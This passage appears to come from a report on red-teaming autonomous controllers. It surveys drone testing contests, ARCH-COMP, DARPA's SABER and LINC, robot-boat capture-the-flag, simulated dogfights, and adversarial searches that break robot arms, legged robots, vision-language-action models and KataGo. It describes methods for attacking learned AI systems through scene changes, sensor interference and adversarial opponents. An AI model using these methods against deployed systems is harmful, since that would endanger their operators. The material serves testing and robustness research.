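*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules of the drone track. A program may place up to four boxes in a marked area. The boxes must stand on the ground, rise above the drone's flight height and not overlap. They must leave a safe route, so a long wall across the drone's path is not allowed. The drone fails if it comes within 1.5 metres of a box, even if it completes its mission. Each program may simulate up to 200 flights for each of six missions.

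The programs reported the failures they had found, and the organisers reran up to 20 per mission, five times each because simulated flights vary. A flight earned five points if the drone came within 25 centimetres of a box, two if it came within a metre and one if it came within 1.5 metres. The organisers divided the average by the flight time and by the square of the number of boxes, so a test with two boxes earned four times as much as an equally dangerous and equally long test with four. They also deducted points for nearly identical flights.

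The reruns changed the results. A program called CAMBA reported 33 failures for one mission but scored zero on it. Under the scoring rules, this can happen if the boxes broke a rule, the drone stayed far enough from the boxes in the reruns, or the flights were too similar to count. CAMBA still came third overall.

WOGAN-UAV won with 53.69 points, ahead of TUMB with 52.00. WOGAN-UAV uses the same general method as WOGAN, which had found only two failures in Dave-2 a year earlier. DeepHyperion-UAV came fourth overall but first on the hardest mission. As in the road contests, a red team's apparent strength depends on the system it attacks, and even on the mission.

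#### How the 2025 winner screened its tests

In 2025, ICST, the International Conference on Software Testing, Verification and Validation, joined SBFT as a second venue with a separate ranking. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes the program that won overall across both venues. The ICST ranking used three missions, according to *ICST 2025 UAV testing competition* (Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues, 2025), while SBFT had used six in 2024.

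Shrinah and Eder started from the planner's cost function, which favours paths that point towards the goal. Their program places a long, narrow box across the drone's route, with one-third of its length on one side and two-thirds on the other. It angles the box so that flying along the shorter part keeps the drone pointing closer to the goal, so the planner chooses that side. It then places a second, longer box close to the first and at right angles to it. When the drone rounds the first box and turns back towards the goal, the second box stops it from swinging wide, so it has to fly an S-shaped path close to the boxes. The program picks the exact sizes, angles and positions at random within set ranges.

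Some of these layouts endanger the drone and others do not, and a full simulation of one flight can take several minutes. Shrinah and Eder therefore built a simplified simulator that is about ten times faster. It works as follows:

1. It creates an artificial depth image of the boxes from the drone's current position.
2. It runs the same planner that the full simulation uses, which takes about 8 milliseconds.
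3. It assumes that 100 milliseconds have passed and moves the drone in a straight line towards the planner's next point, at up to 3 metres per second. If the drone has to turn sharply, it moves a shorter distance.
4. It repeats these steps and records how close the drone comes to a box.

The program runs a full simulation only if the simplified one predicts a dangerous flight. Suppose a full simulation takes five minutes, a simplified one takes 30 seconds, and one layout in 20 is dangerous. Simulating 100 layouts in full takes 500 minutes and finds five failures. Running the simplified simulation on all 100 takes 50 minutes. If it flags the five dangerous layouts and five safe ones, simulating those ten in full takes another 50 minutes. The program then finds the same five failures in 100 minutes, a fifth of the time.

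Screening can also miss failures, because a layout that the simplified simulator wrongly predicts to be safe is never run in the full one. The simplified simulator leaves out the flight controller and most of the drone's physics, so it will probably miss cases in which the planner chooses a safe path but the drone overshoots it. The full simulations reveal false alarms but not these missed failures, so the layouts rejected in screening are weak evidence of safety. The full simulator also differs from real flight.

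Shrinah and Eder had an advantage over red teams attacking Dave-2 because the drone's planner was hand-written. They could read its cost function, work out where it would lead the drone, and explain afterwards why the drone flew too close. Dave-2 has no written rule that favours one path over another, and the programs that attacked it relied mainly on trial and feedback. A readable planner can still fail, and in 2024 three of the programs in the drone contest caused valid failures on all six missions. The drone and road contests used different tasks and failure criteria, so the drone results can't show which type of controller is safer.

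The scoring of variety changed too. The 2024 contest compared flight paths. Tessolve's *Model based UAV test case generation* (2025), a set of slides on the winning program, gives a diversity score based on how much the areas of two tests overlap. Under this score, the same arrangement of obstacles in two places could count as two different tests. For 2026, ICST asked for obstacles that cause crashes or large deviations from the planned path. The organisers' *UAV Testing Competition Dataset* also records the wind in each simulated flight, which the 2024 organisers had hoped to add.

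### Checking the failures that red teams report

A red team can mistakenly report a failure. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems, has checked reported failures in its falsification category since 2021. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest round, in which seven tools took part. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Participants ran the tools on their own computers and submitted the exact inputs that they believed had caused failures. Khandait then used a separate checker to test whether the inputs were within the permitted range and broke the requirement.

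The systems under test include a car's transmission, a pacemaker and an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance, and some have neural-network controllers. One such controller holds a magnet in the air at a commanded height, which the tool varies during the run. Whenever the error in the magnet's height exceeds 0.005 + 0.03 × the commanded height (0.065 at a commanded height of 2), the magnet must return to within that limit within two seconds and stay there for at least one second.

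A search method called Part-X broke this requirement in all ten trials under two sets of rules. It needed 15 simulations on average when the commanded height could jump as often as every three seconds, and 146 when the height could take only three constant values, each held for a third of the run. The controller was the same in both cases, so the narrower choice of inputs made its failures harder to find.

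#### Reported and confirmed failures

The checker confirmed all of Part-X's failures in the magnet test. Part-X also reported failures in all ten trials for two requirements of a fuel controller, but the checker confirmed none of them. The competition report does not explain these cases, though it traces several other mismatches to their causes.

Rounding caused the checker to reject some valid tests. In the fuel-control test, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. A tool called ARIsTEO used angles just below that limit, but the results file rounded them to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them as inadmissible.

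Another cause was that the tool FalCAuN evaluates a run only at certain moments. Suppose the gap between two cars must reach 15 metres at least once every 30 seconds, and FalCAuN checks it every five seconds. If the gap exceeds 15 metres for only two seconds between checks, the tool may report a failure even though the cars met the requirement.

The checker made mistakes as well. It rejected some failures that ARIsTEO and another tool, ATheNA, had reported in the magnet test, but people who inspected those runs by hand found that the failures were real. The checker's developer had not taken part that year and the organisers did not have time to find the fault, so they listed the two tools' results as correct.

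These errors can mislead anyone who uses failure counts to judge a controller. A weak search makes the controller look safer than it is, while false reports make it look worse and may prompt needless retraining. False reports are fairly easy to catch because each one comes with an input that someone else can rerun. A search that finds nothing produces no such input, so an outsider can check that the tool ran and that its tests were admissible, but not that no failure remains.

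#### When a search finds nothing

Khandait and colleagues also invited estimates of the share of permitted inputs that would break a requirement, which would be especially useful when a search finds no failure. Only Part-X provided them, and its estimates are hard to rely on. In a test with a line of five cars, Part-X found no failure of one requirement in ten trials and estimated the upper limit of the share as zero, to the precision reported. Another tool broke the same requirement in all ten of its trials, and the checker confirmed every failure. For one of the transmission requirements, Part-X found a confirmed failure in every trial but still estimated the upper limit as zero. Khandait and colleagues published these estimates without analysing them in depth.

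The 2025 round also introduced five new test systems built from neural networks. No tool broke SB2, one of the five. The competition's results don't show whether SB2 has no failures within the permitted inputs or has failures that the tools missed.

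## Live exercises with ground vehicles, boats and aircraft

A road contest in a simulator can test several hundred roads in three hours. Live exercises allow far fewer runs because each one needs a real vehicle, a test site and a crew. But they expose the controller to real glare, wind, mud and worn parts, including conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

The main public example of a live red-team exercise is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a 24-month program that DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced in March 2025. Researchers had already found many ways to mislead AI systems, but mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could inspect the AI. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), those findings don't necessarily show how well the attacks would work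 in real operations.

### The SABER exercises

The blue teams provide vehicles and drones they have already developed. The red team consists of contractors, who build the tools, and a government team, which plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. The red team can alter the surroundings or interfere with the sensors, data and software that the AI depends on, so only some of its attacks are environment changes. It may not take over the steering directly, because SABER covers only failures that come about through the AI.

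*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the program manager's slides for bidders, describes two series of exercises in which the teams have opposite aims. DARPA's solicitation of the same title (2025), published the same day, adds the schedule and the likely sensors.

| | First series | Second series |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
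| Program months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Blue team's aim | Raise average speed on the way to a goal | Complete more missions |
| Red team's aim | Lower average speed | Make more missions fail |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical and thermal cameras |

Each series has four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. In the other three, it also uses the tools the contractors have built for the program.

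The red team can learn from each experiment. The blue team will get feedback, but according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), making the blue team's systems more robust is outside the program's scope. SABER therefore has no equivalent of the repair rounds in Christiano's scheme.

The solicitation ruled out giving the red team passwords or copies of the AI model in advance. According to the FAQ issued later that month, experiments would cover four levels of access, from "white-box" (full knowledge of the system) to "hidden-box" (the most restricted). Readers of a SABER result will need to know which level applied.

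Average speed is a graded measure with no failure criterion, and it can hide bad decisions. A vehicle that slows down because it can't tell a shadow from a ditch may be acting sensibly, but its average falls. The average stays high for a vehicle that mistakes a ditch for a shadow and happens to miss the ditch.

### Scoring the red team

DARPA scores each experiment with a number it calls AI red team effectiveness:

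R = 1/(w_P·P + w_T·T + w_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost, both scaled between 0 and 1. The weights w_P, w_T and w_C add to 1. An attack that uses the maximum time and money and has no effect scores 1, the minimum. The score rises as attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper.

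If the three weights are equal, R can be calculated from a simple average. In one experiment, an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed to 60% of normal, so P is 0.6. T is 0.5 and C is 0.4, so the average is 0.5 and R is 2.0. In a later experiment on the same, unchanged vehicle, the red team uses a better attack for which P, T and C are all 0.4, and R rises by 25% to 2.5.

R therefore measures the red team's performance. DARPA acknowledges this in the solicitation, describing the score as a more direct measure of the government team's performance. The targets for the second, third and fourth experiments are scores 10%, 20% and 40% above the baseline. In the example, the red team could reach the 40% target without slowing the vehicle any further. If it halved the time and cost and left P at 0.6, R would rise 43% to about 2.86.

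The score is also a poor way to compare vehicles. Suppose one vehicle averages 30 km/h normally and 18 km/h under attack, while another averages 10 km/h normally and 9 km/h under attack. With T and C as in the first attack, R is 2.0 against the first vehicle and 1.67 against the second. The lower score makes the second vehicle look more secure, even though the first is twice as fast under attack. DARPA may also change the weights between the two series, which would make their scores impossible to compare directly.

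With few runs, chance can also change the score. Suppose the testers calculate P from five runs with the attack and five without, and speeds vary by about 20% from run to run. Their estimate of P would typically be off by about 0.08. If time and cost stay the same, the first target requires P to fall from 0.60 to 0.46. That drop of 0.14 is less than twice the typical error.

#### Two problems with the slides

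In Bastian's slides, P is a negative measure N divided by a positive measure B. For the ground vehicle, both are average speeds, so the ratio works as intended. But for the drone, N is the mission failure rate and B is the mission success rate.

Suppose a drone completes 90% of its missions when nobody interferes. A mild attack cuts this to 72%, and a severe one to 18%. The solicitation uses the same measure with and without the attack, so P is 0.8 for the mild attack and 0.2 for the severe one. With the measures on the slides, P is 28/90, or 0.31, for the mild attack and 82/90, or 0.91, for the severe one. The slides' version, unlike the solicitation's, would give the red team a lower score for the more damaging attack, which can't be what DARPA wants.

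Bastian also offers 1/R as a proxy for operational security risk, but it moves in the wrong direction in the ground-vehicle example. The risk is greater when an enemy can slow the vehicle down more, in less time and at the same cost, yet 1/R falls from 0.5 to 0.4. R itself would rise with the risk. Neither number includes how often an enemy would attempt the attack, so neither can serve as a failure rate.

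#### No public results yet

DARPA does not appear to have published results from either series as of early December 2026. The FAQ gave November 2025 as the expected start, but contracts came later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract and said its field tests were still to come.

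If the 24 months began in February 2026, the first three ground-vehicle experiments were due in June, August and November. Their results may never be fully public, because participants need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. The lack of published failures is therefore not evidence that the vehicles withstood the tests.

### Damage and rough conditions without an opponent

An earlier DARPA program, Learning Introspective Control (LINC), subjected vehicles to damage and rough conditions, but no red team is described. LINC aimed to improve the controller, a task SABER leaves to others.

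DARPA's *LINC* describes software that keeps learning while the vehicle operates. It continually compares the sensor readings with a learned model of how the vehicle normally behaves. If the difference could make the vehicle unstable, the software changes the control law (the rule that turns readings into commands) and informs the operator.

DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) reports tests on small Army robots, which stood in for larger vehicles on an obstacle course at Sandia National Laboratories. After high winds damaged one robot's treads, it finished the uphill course by positioning its body like a sail so that the wind helped push it. DARPA reported that the software worked as intended but gave no success rate.

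The available figures come from a contractor, Aurora Flight Sciences, which tested uncrewed boats with two laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Unmanned Systems Technology, the boats spent 63% of the time in the safe operating zone under manual control, 82% with what Aurora calls AI-assisted control, and 94% with AI-guided control. Compared with manual control, recovery time was 34% shorter with AI assistance and 61% shorter with AI guidance. These figures suggest that the software helped under the test conditions. They can't give a failure rate for ordinary use unless the hazards in the tests were about as common and as severe as those at sea.

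They also do not show how the software would cope with an opponent. A broken thruster stays broken in the same way after the controller has learned to compensate for it, but a red team could watch how the controller compensates and choose its next change to defeat that strategy.

A pass is also harder to interpret when the controller changes during the run. Two boats that leave the dock with identical software may respond differently to the same wave an hour later, because each has adapted to the conditions it encountered. The test is then evidence about how the software learns under those conditions, and checking a particular decision also requires a record of the control law in use at the time.

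### Capture-the-flag with robot boats

In a contest between controllers, each side is part of the other's environment. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that six teams from universities and defence laboratories held at sea in October 2023. The teams played 22 games, lasting about three and a half hours in total, with two robot boats on each side.

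A team earned one point for grabbing the opponents' flag and two more for bringing it home. A boat could tag an opponent that entered its half, and the tagged boat had to return to its own base before playing on. A boat that left the field also counted as tagged.

| Averages per game | Default opponent | Other rule-based boats | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 9 | 15 | 20 |
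| Flags grabbed | 3 | 4 | Under 1 |
| Flags brought home | 1 | 2 | Under 1 |
| Opponents tagged | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 5 | 8 | Under 1 |

The default opponent used one boat to attack and one to defend, and neither reacted to the other side. The most successful rule-based strategies let boats change roles. In one, both boats attacked until an opponent entered their half, then both went back to tag it.

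The learned controllers were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They tagged as many opponents as the better rule-based boats did, but rarely attacked, and often stayed near their own flag or along the edge of the field. Beason and colleagues think this is because a boat has to take many actions in sequence before it earns any reward for attacking, so the boats seldom earned that reward in training. The standard reward also gave 50 points for grabbing a flag and took away 100 for being tagged or leaving the field, although the teams used modified versions.

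Because the learned boats stayed near the edge, strong winds and waves at sea pushed several of them out of bounds. A late change of location also caused errors in their configuration files and reduced the number of games. The researchers say more work is needed before drawing a firm conclusion about learned controllers. The averages also combine games against different opponents. In some games, two learned teams faced each other and hardly engaged, which lowered the average for learned controllers.

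Every boat also had to carry a run-time monitor, separate software that can override the controller. The monitor stopped a boat that came too close to another and slowly brought back any boat that left the field. One rule-based strategy exploited this slow return by forcing an evasive opponent out of bounds and then going for the flag. This is a good way to win this game, but it would not help under rules that let a boat return at full speed.

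### Simulated dogfights and AI-flown F-16s

A contest record can obscure failures that a red team would report. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a DARPA contest in which eight teams entered AI pilots in simulated one-on-one dogfights. In the August 2020 final, Heron Systems' agent beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. A red team testing Heron's agent would have recorded the four losses as failures and looked for what they had in common.

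Heron's agent then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, who flew in the simulator with a virtual-reality headset, and won all five engagements. This is a small sample, since an agent that won only 55% of its engagements would still win five in a row about one time in 20. The pilot lasted longer in the fifth engagement by switching to aggressive manoeuvres. With hundreds of attempts, a red team could have found out whether those manoeuvres exposed a weakness.

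The match was also easier for the agent than a real dogfight would be, because the agent received exact data on the fight, which DeMay and colleagues call perfect state information. A real aircraft has to work out where its opponent is from imperfect sensors. The result is good evidence that the agent could beat this pilot under these rules, but it does not show how the agent would do with realistic sensors or against opponents who had time to study it.

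The preliminary rounds were a weaker test because teams could train their agents against the kinds of opponent they would face. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which ran the contest, built the opponents for the first two events and gave competitors practice versions beforehand. In the later rounds, the teams' agents fought each other, which made the wins more informative.

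DARPA later moved from simulated dogfights to real aircraft. According to DARPA (2026), earlier flights of the X-62A, a specially modified fighter, proved that an AI agent could fly a jet in a dogfight. In July 2026, the agency announced that an AI agent was also flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A human pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between AI and human control.

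The announcement presents the flights as a test of the equipment needed to develop combat AI. It doesn't report contest results or how often the pilots took over. The takeover rate would matter for judging the agent, because once a pilot intervenes, nobody sees what the agent would have done next. DARPA plans to test several agents in flight, then run exercises with more than one aircraft. James Valpiani, the program manager at the time, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in war.

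## Laboratory searches for a change that breaks a controller

Researchers can simulate thousands of runs to find a change that does great harm, then reproduce it physically and test it on a real machine. They have searched over object shapes, sequences of pushes, scene layouts and opponents' behaviour. Many then retrained the controller on the failures they found, so their experiments also give evidence on whether retraining fixes only those failures or the whole class they belong to.

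### Reshaping an object until a robot arm fails

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the objects a robot arm had to handle. They tested a network that chooses where to grip household objects, two controllers that insert a plug into a socket, and one that opens drawers. The red team could change only an object's shape, and the altered object had to remain a plausible version of the original.

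The search works as follows:

1. The object is a computer model made of small triangles. A person, or an AI model that processes images and text, picks some points on its surface as handles and others as anchors.
2. Software moves the handles, holds the anchors in place and spreads the deformation smoothly over the rest of the surface.
3. The unchanged controller attempts its task with the new shape many times in simulation, from random starting positions.
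4. The search keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, moves some of their handles at random, and repeats the process.

In the notation used earlier, x is the set of handle movements, A is the set of plausible shapes, and c(x) is the success rate.

With the better of the two ways of choosing handles, the search cut each controller's success rate by 74% to 99% of its original value. When the researchers also limited how far the handles could move on average, the cut was 43% to 61%. Even random movements of randomly chosen handles cut the gripping network's success by 63% on average across 22 objects, compared with 76% for the full method.

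The researchers 3D-printed two of the failing plugs and tested each one 40 times on a real arm. The arm inserted the original plug in 90% of trials, one altered plug in 55%, and the other in 22.5%. With so few trials, the true rate for the worse plug could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%, still far below 90%. The gripping failures found in simulation also occurred on real hardware. Success fell from 80% to 30% with a reshaped mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% with a reshaped screwdriver, in 20 trials each. These figures don't estimate how often the controller would fail in use, because the search selected shapes that made it fail.

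Next, the researchers retrained a separate copy of the plug controller for each failing plug, using that plug and the original. On the real arm, success rose from 22.5% to 90% with one failing plug and from 55% to 82.5% with the other. They report no loss on the original plug, but in simulation, the success rate on that plug fell from 96% to 87.5% for the copy trained on the worse plug. They did not test either copy on the other's failing plug, which would have helped to show whether a copy had learned to handle altered plugs in general or just one more shape.

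Goel's master's thesis, *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (2026), partly fills that gap. The original search takes hours per object. Goel used its results to train a network called CrashGen, which proposes a deformation in seconds and produced failing shapes for over 80% of the objects left out of its training. Goel then retrained the gripping network on a mixture of original and CrashGen shapes. This improved the gripping network's success on left-out objects by up to 21% in simulation and up to 30% on a real robot, compared with retraining on original shapes alone. These are best cases, but they suggest that the retraining also helped with shapes it did not include.

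### Toppling a four-legged robot

Random changes exposed the weakness in the gripping network, but they can miss others. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first tested a simple learned controller that walked ANYmal, a four-legged robot, forward on flat ground in simulation. They allowed pushes of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal direction. Four standard tests with random pushes produced no falls in 1,000 trials, but an adversary that learned when and where to push made the robot fall every time.

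The adversary is also a network, which receives the robot's state and chooses the next push. It loses reward for every moment the robot stays up and earns extra reward when the robot tilts, shakes or exceeds its motor limits, so it can learn from attacks that almost work. The researchers also penalised abrupt changes in the adversary's output, because early versions flipped between extreme values, which real disturbances rarely do.

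The choice of reward for the adversary was critical. When the researchers gave the adversary the opposite of the robot's own reward, it made the robot walk badly but not fall, because a robot that kept stumbling produced more reward for the adversary than one that had fallen.

People found the weakness hard to exploit. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. The volunteers could push the robot and override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and their average times to make it fall ranged from 4 to 11.5 seconds. A learned adversary with similar limits on what it could observe and how fast it could act took 1.4 seconds. If only the other 97 volunteers had tested the controller, their failure would have been poor evidence that it was safe.

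#### Small disturbances in combination

The second controller was much stronger. It had driven ANYmal in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves, and rarely failed in the field. The adversary could use three kinds of disturbance:

- movement commands of up to 0.5 metres per second forwards, backwards or sideways, and up to 0.5 radians per second in turning
- errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own orientation
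- forces of up to 15 newtons on its feet

None of the three changes alone made the robot fall, but every combination of two or more did. A red team that tested them one at a time would have missed these failures.

Only the forces are clearly an environment change as defined here, since the orientation errors falsify the controller's input. The errors were realistic in size, though, as Shi and colleagues measured natural errors of almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground. They could not reproduce the foot forces on the real robot, so they attacked it with commands and orientation errors alone. The robot lost its balance when the errors could reach 3 degrees and stayed up when the limit was 2, as it had in simulation.

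The adversary used the terrain without altering it. On simulated stairs, it turned the robot towards an edge before toppling it there, while on flat ground it attacked immediately.

These attacks can also work against controllers that are not learned. The same method toppled a simulated robot whose controller calculates its movements from a model of the robot's physics.

### Rearranging the scene for a robot model

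Since 2025, much of this work has moved to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. A developer can use one model for many tasks, so there are many more possible scenes than for a walking controller.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on ten simulated tasks such as picking up a bowl. Its method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and the colours of the background and reflections. If a change means the instruction no longer matches the scene, for example by moving the bowl away from the plate it should be next to, the software shifts the objects just enough to make them match again.

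Q-DEG sorts scenes into a grid and searches for a scene with a high failure rate in each cell. The grid serves the same purpose as the feature map in the road contests, but its two dimensions come from the model's internal activity at the start of the run. Two scenes that look different to a person can therefore share a cell if they produce similar initial activity in the model.

The models succeeded in 96% to 98% of runs on the original tasks, but in 28% to 77% of runs on scenes that Q-DEG and two simpler searches found. Each search had up to 3,200 runs, four per scene, and a scene entered the collection if the model failed in one, two or three of its four runs. A model that succeeded 90% of the time everywhere would still fail at least once in about a third of scenes, so the collection alone proves little. The lower success rates are convincing because they come from further runs on scenes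 the researchers had set aside.

Zhao and colleagues discarded scenes in which all four runs failed, partly because they needed successful runs for retraining. Like the training scores described earlier, this rule excludes solvable scenes in which the model always fails, along with impossible ones. The number discarded may be large. When the researchers sampled scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, π0-FAST failed so consistently that no scene qualified. An independent planner like the one Mehta and colleagues used could show how many of those scenes had a solution.

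#### Which changes do the damage

Changes that look dramatic to a person can have little effect on a robot model, while changes that look minor can make it fail. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that new lighting lowered one model's success rate by 1.6 percentage points and a new background lowered it by 1.1, while moving the objects lowered it by 21.3. The researchers had given the model the correct location of each object, so it failed because it could not adapt its movements to the new positions, not because it could not find the objects.

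Other models are more sensitive to light. In *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), a real robot grasped objects in 75% of trials under normal conditions and 50% under green light. The green-light test included only 20 attempts, so the drop is barely distinguishable from chance variation.

A tester who changes two things at once can attribute a failure to the wrong one. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), the SmolVLA model's success rate fell from 71% to 12% when researchers made objects heavier and mentioned this in the instruction. Changing the object's name while leaving its weight alone lowered the success rate nearly as much, so most of the drop came from the wording.

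A robot model can also pass a test for a poor reason. *Colosseum V2* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions hardly affected a controller called ACT, but cut the success of π0.5 by 19% on one-armed tasks. ACT probably ignores its instructions. π0.5 seems to have a similar weakness in some familiar scenes. In *LangGap* (2026), it failed all 260 runs in which the instruction named a new destination for the object. A model that follows habit will pass every test in which habit and instruction agree, so its successful runs do not show whether it followed the instruction.

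#### Changes that could have happened anyway

A red team can keep a changed scene fair by allowing only arrangements that someone could have produced by acting normally in the original scene. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) applies this rule to a cooking game in which a controller makes and serves soup. Before the game started, the red team could put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or put onions in a pot. The size of the change was the number of these steps.

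Wang and Liu's search estimated how much each step in altering the kitchen would lower the probability of the controller's usual actions, then combined the steps with the largest effects. This requires access to the network's internals, but it avoids playing a full game for every arrangement. Misplaced kitchen items greatly reduced the rewards of common types of controller. Some controllers earned nothing, so ordinary retraining by reward was useless because there was no success to reinforce. They therefore first trained the controller to act in the altered kitchen roughly as it had in the original, before letting it learn from rewards.

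### Opponents that win by playing badly

An opponent can attack a controller without tampering with its sensors or breaking any rule. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this in simulated sports between two robots, including football penalties and sumo wrestling. The target controllers had learned by playing against versions of themselves, a method called self-play. The researchers kept each controller fixed and trained an opponent against it for less than 3% as many time steps as the controller had trained.

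In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of matches, while the trained adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical one. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, so the adversary had won through what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way. Against a normal blocker, the blinded runner did worse, as expected, losing 78% of games instead of 47%.

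A blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of games against the runner, so odd behaviour alone rarely beat it. The adversary had found particular postures to which the runner responded badly. Testing with random odd behaviour would have made the runner seem robust, just as random pushes did for the four-legged robot.

The method worked better in some settings than in others. In sumo, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three controllers lost 88% of its matches to this adversary, but against the other two the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It also did poorly when the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies, perhaps because the adversary then had fewer joints with which to influence what the other controller observed.

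### Why average strength did not protect a Go program

The simulated wrestlers and footballers were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested that possibility in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

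The first adversary beat KataGo's network without search by getting it to end the game too early. The researchers then added a hand-written rule to prevent this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the protected program, and it exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

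This second adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a superhuman setting. Giving KataGo more search lowered the adversary's win rate only slowly. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Human amateurs could beat the adversary because it was a weak player that had learned to exploit one opponent.

A person could exploit the weakness repeatedly without computer help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

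#### Averages and worst cases

Average strength did not rule this out because it depends on how often each situation arises. Let p(x) be the probability that an opponent plays in style x, and let w(x) be the program's chance of winning against that style. Then

average strength = Σ p(x) w(x)

worst-case strength = the smallest w(x)

Suppose that KataGo loses every game in which a ring forms, and that rings form in one ordinary game in 100,000. Removing this weakness would raise its average win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, too little to detect in any normal tournament. But an opponent who can produce a ring in nearly every game would win nearly every game.

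Training by self-play makes such a gap easy to miss because both players are versions of the same program and tend to share the same blind spot, so neither has a reason to build a ring or learns how to judge one. An idealised form of self-play would eventually make the program impossible to exploit, but real training stops far short of that. People had also used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. That use had tested the program mainly in the situations that ordinary players create.

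The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so a single scale of skill can't rank all three. A controller's score against a range of strong opponents therefore doesn't guarantee its score against a weak but unusual one. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the gap between the two scores may differ in other systems.

### Retraining the Go programs and attacking them again

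After a repair, a tester can repeat the old attack, try similar attacks that the training left out, or train a new attacker against the repaired program. The Go experiments show how much the results of these tests can differ.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, at first as the starting point for only 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

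In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the Go program to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the vulnerability. The table includes the May 2023 result for comparison.

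| Go program | Attacker's wins | Visits per move by the Go program |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023, different attack | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of repair | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

In all but one of these cases, the attacker still won by capturing a ring. In the exception, the attacker got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rules then stopped it from taking one back. The new ring attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. A person who has learned to watch for rings finds all of them about equally easy to stop, but a program trained against one version often failed against the next.

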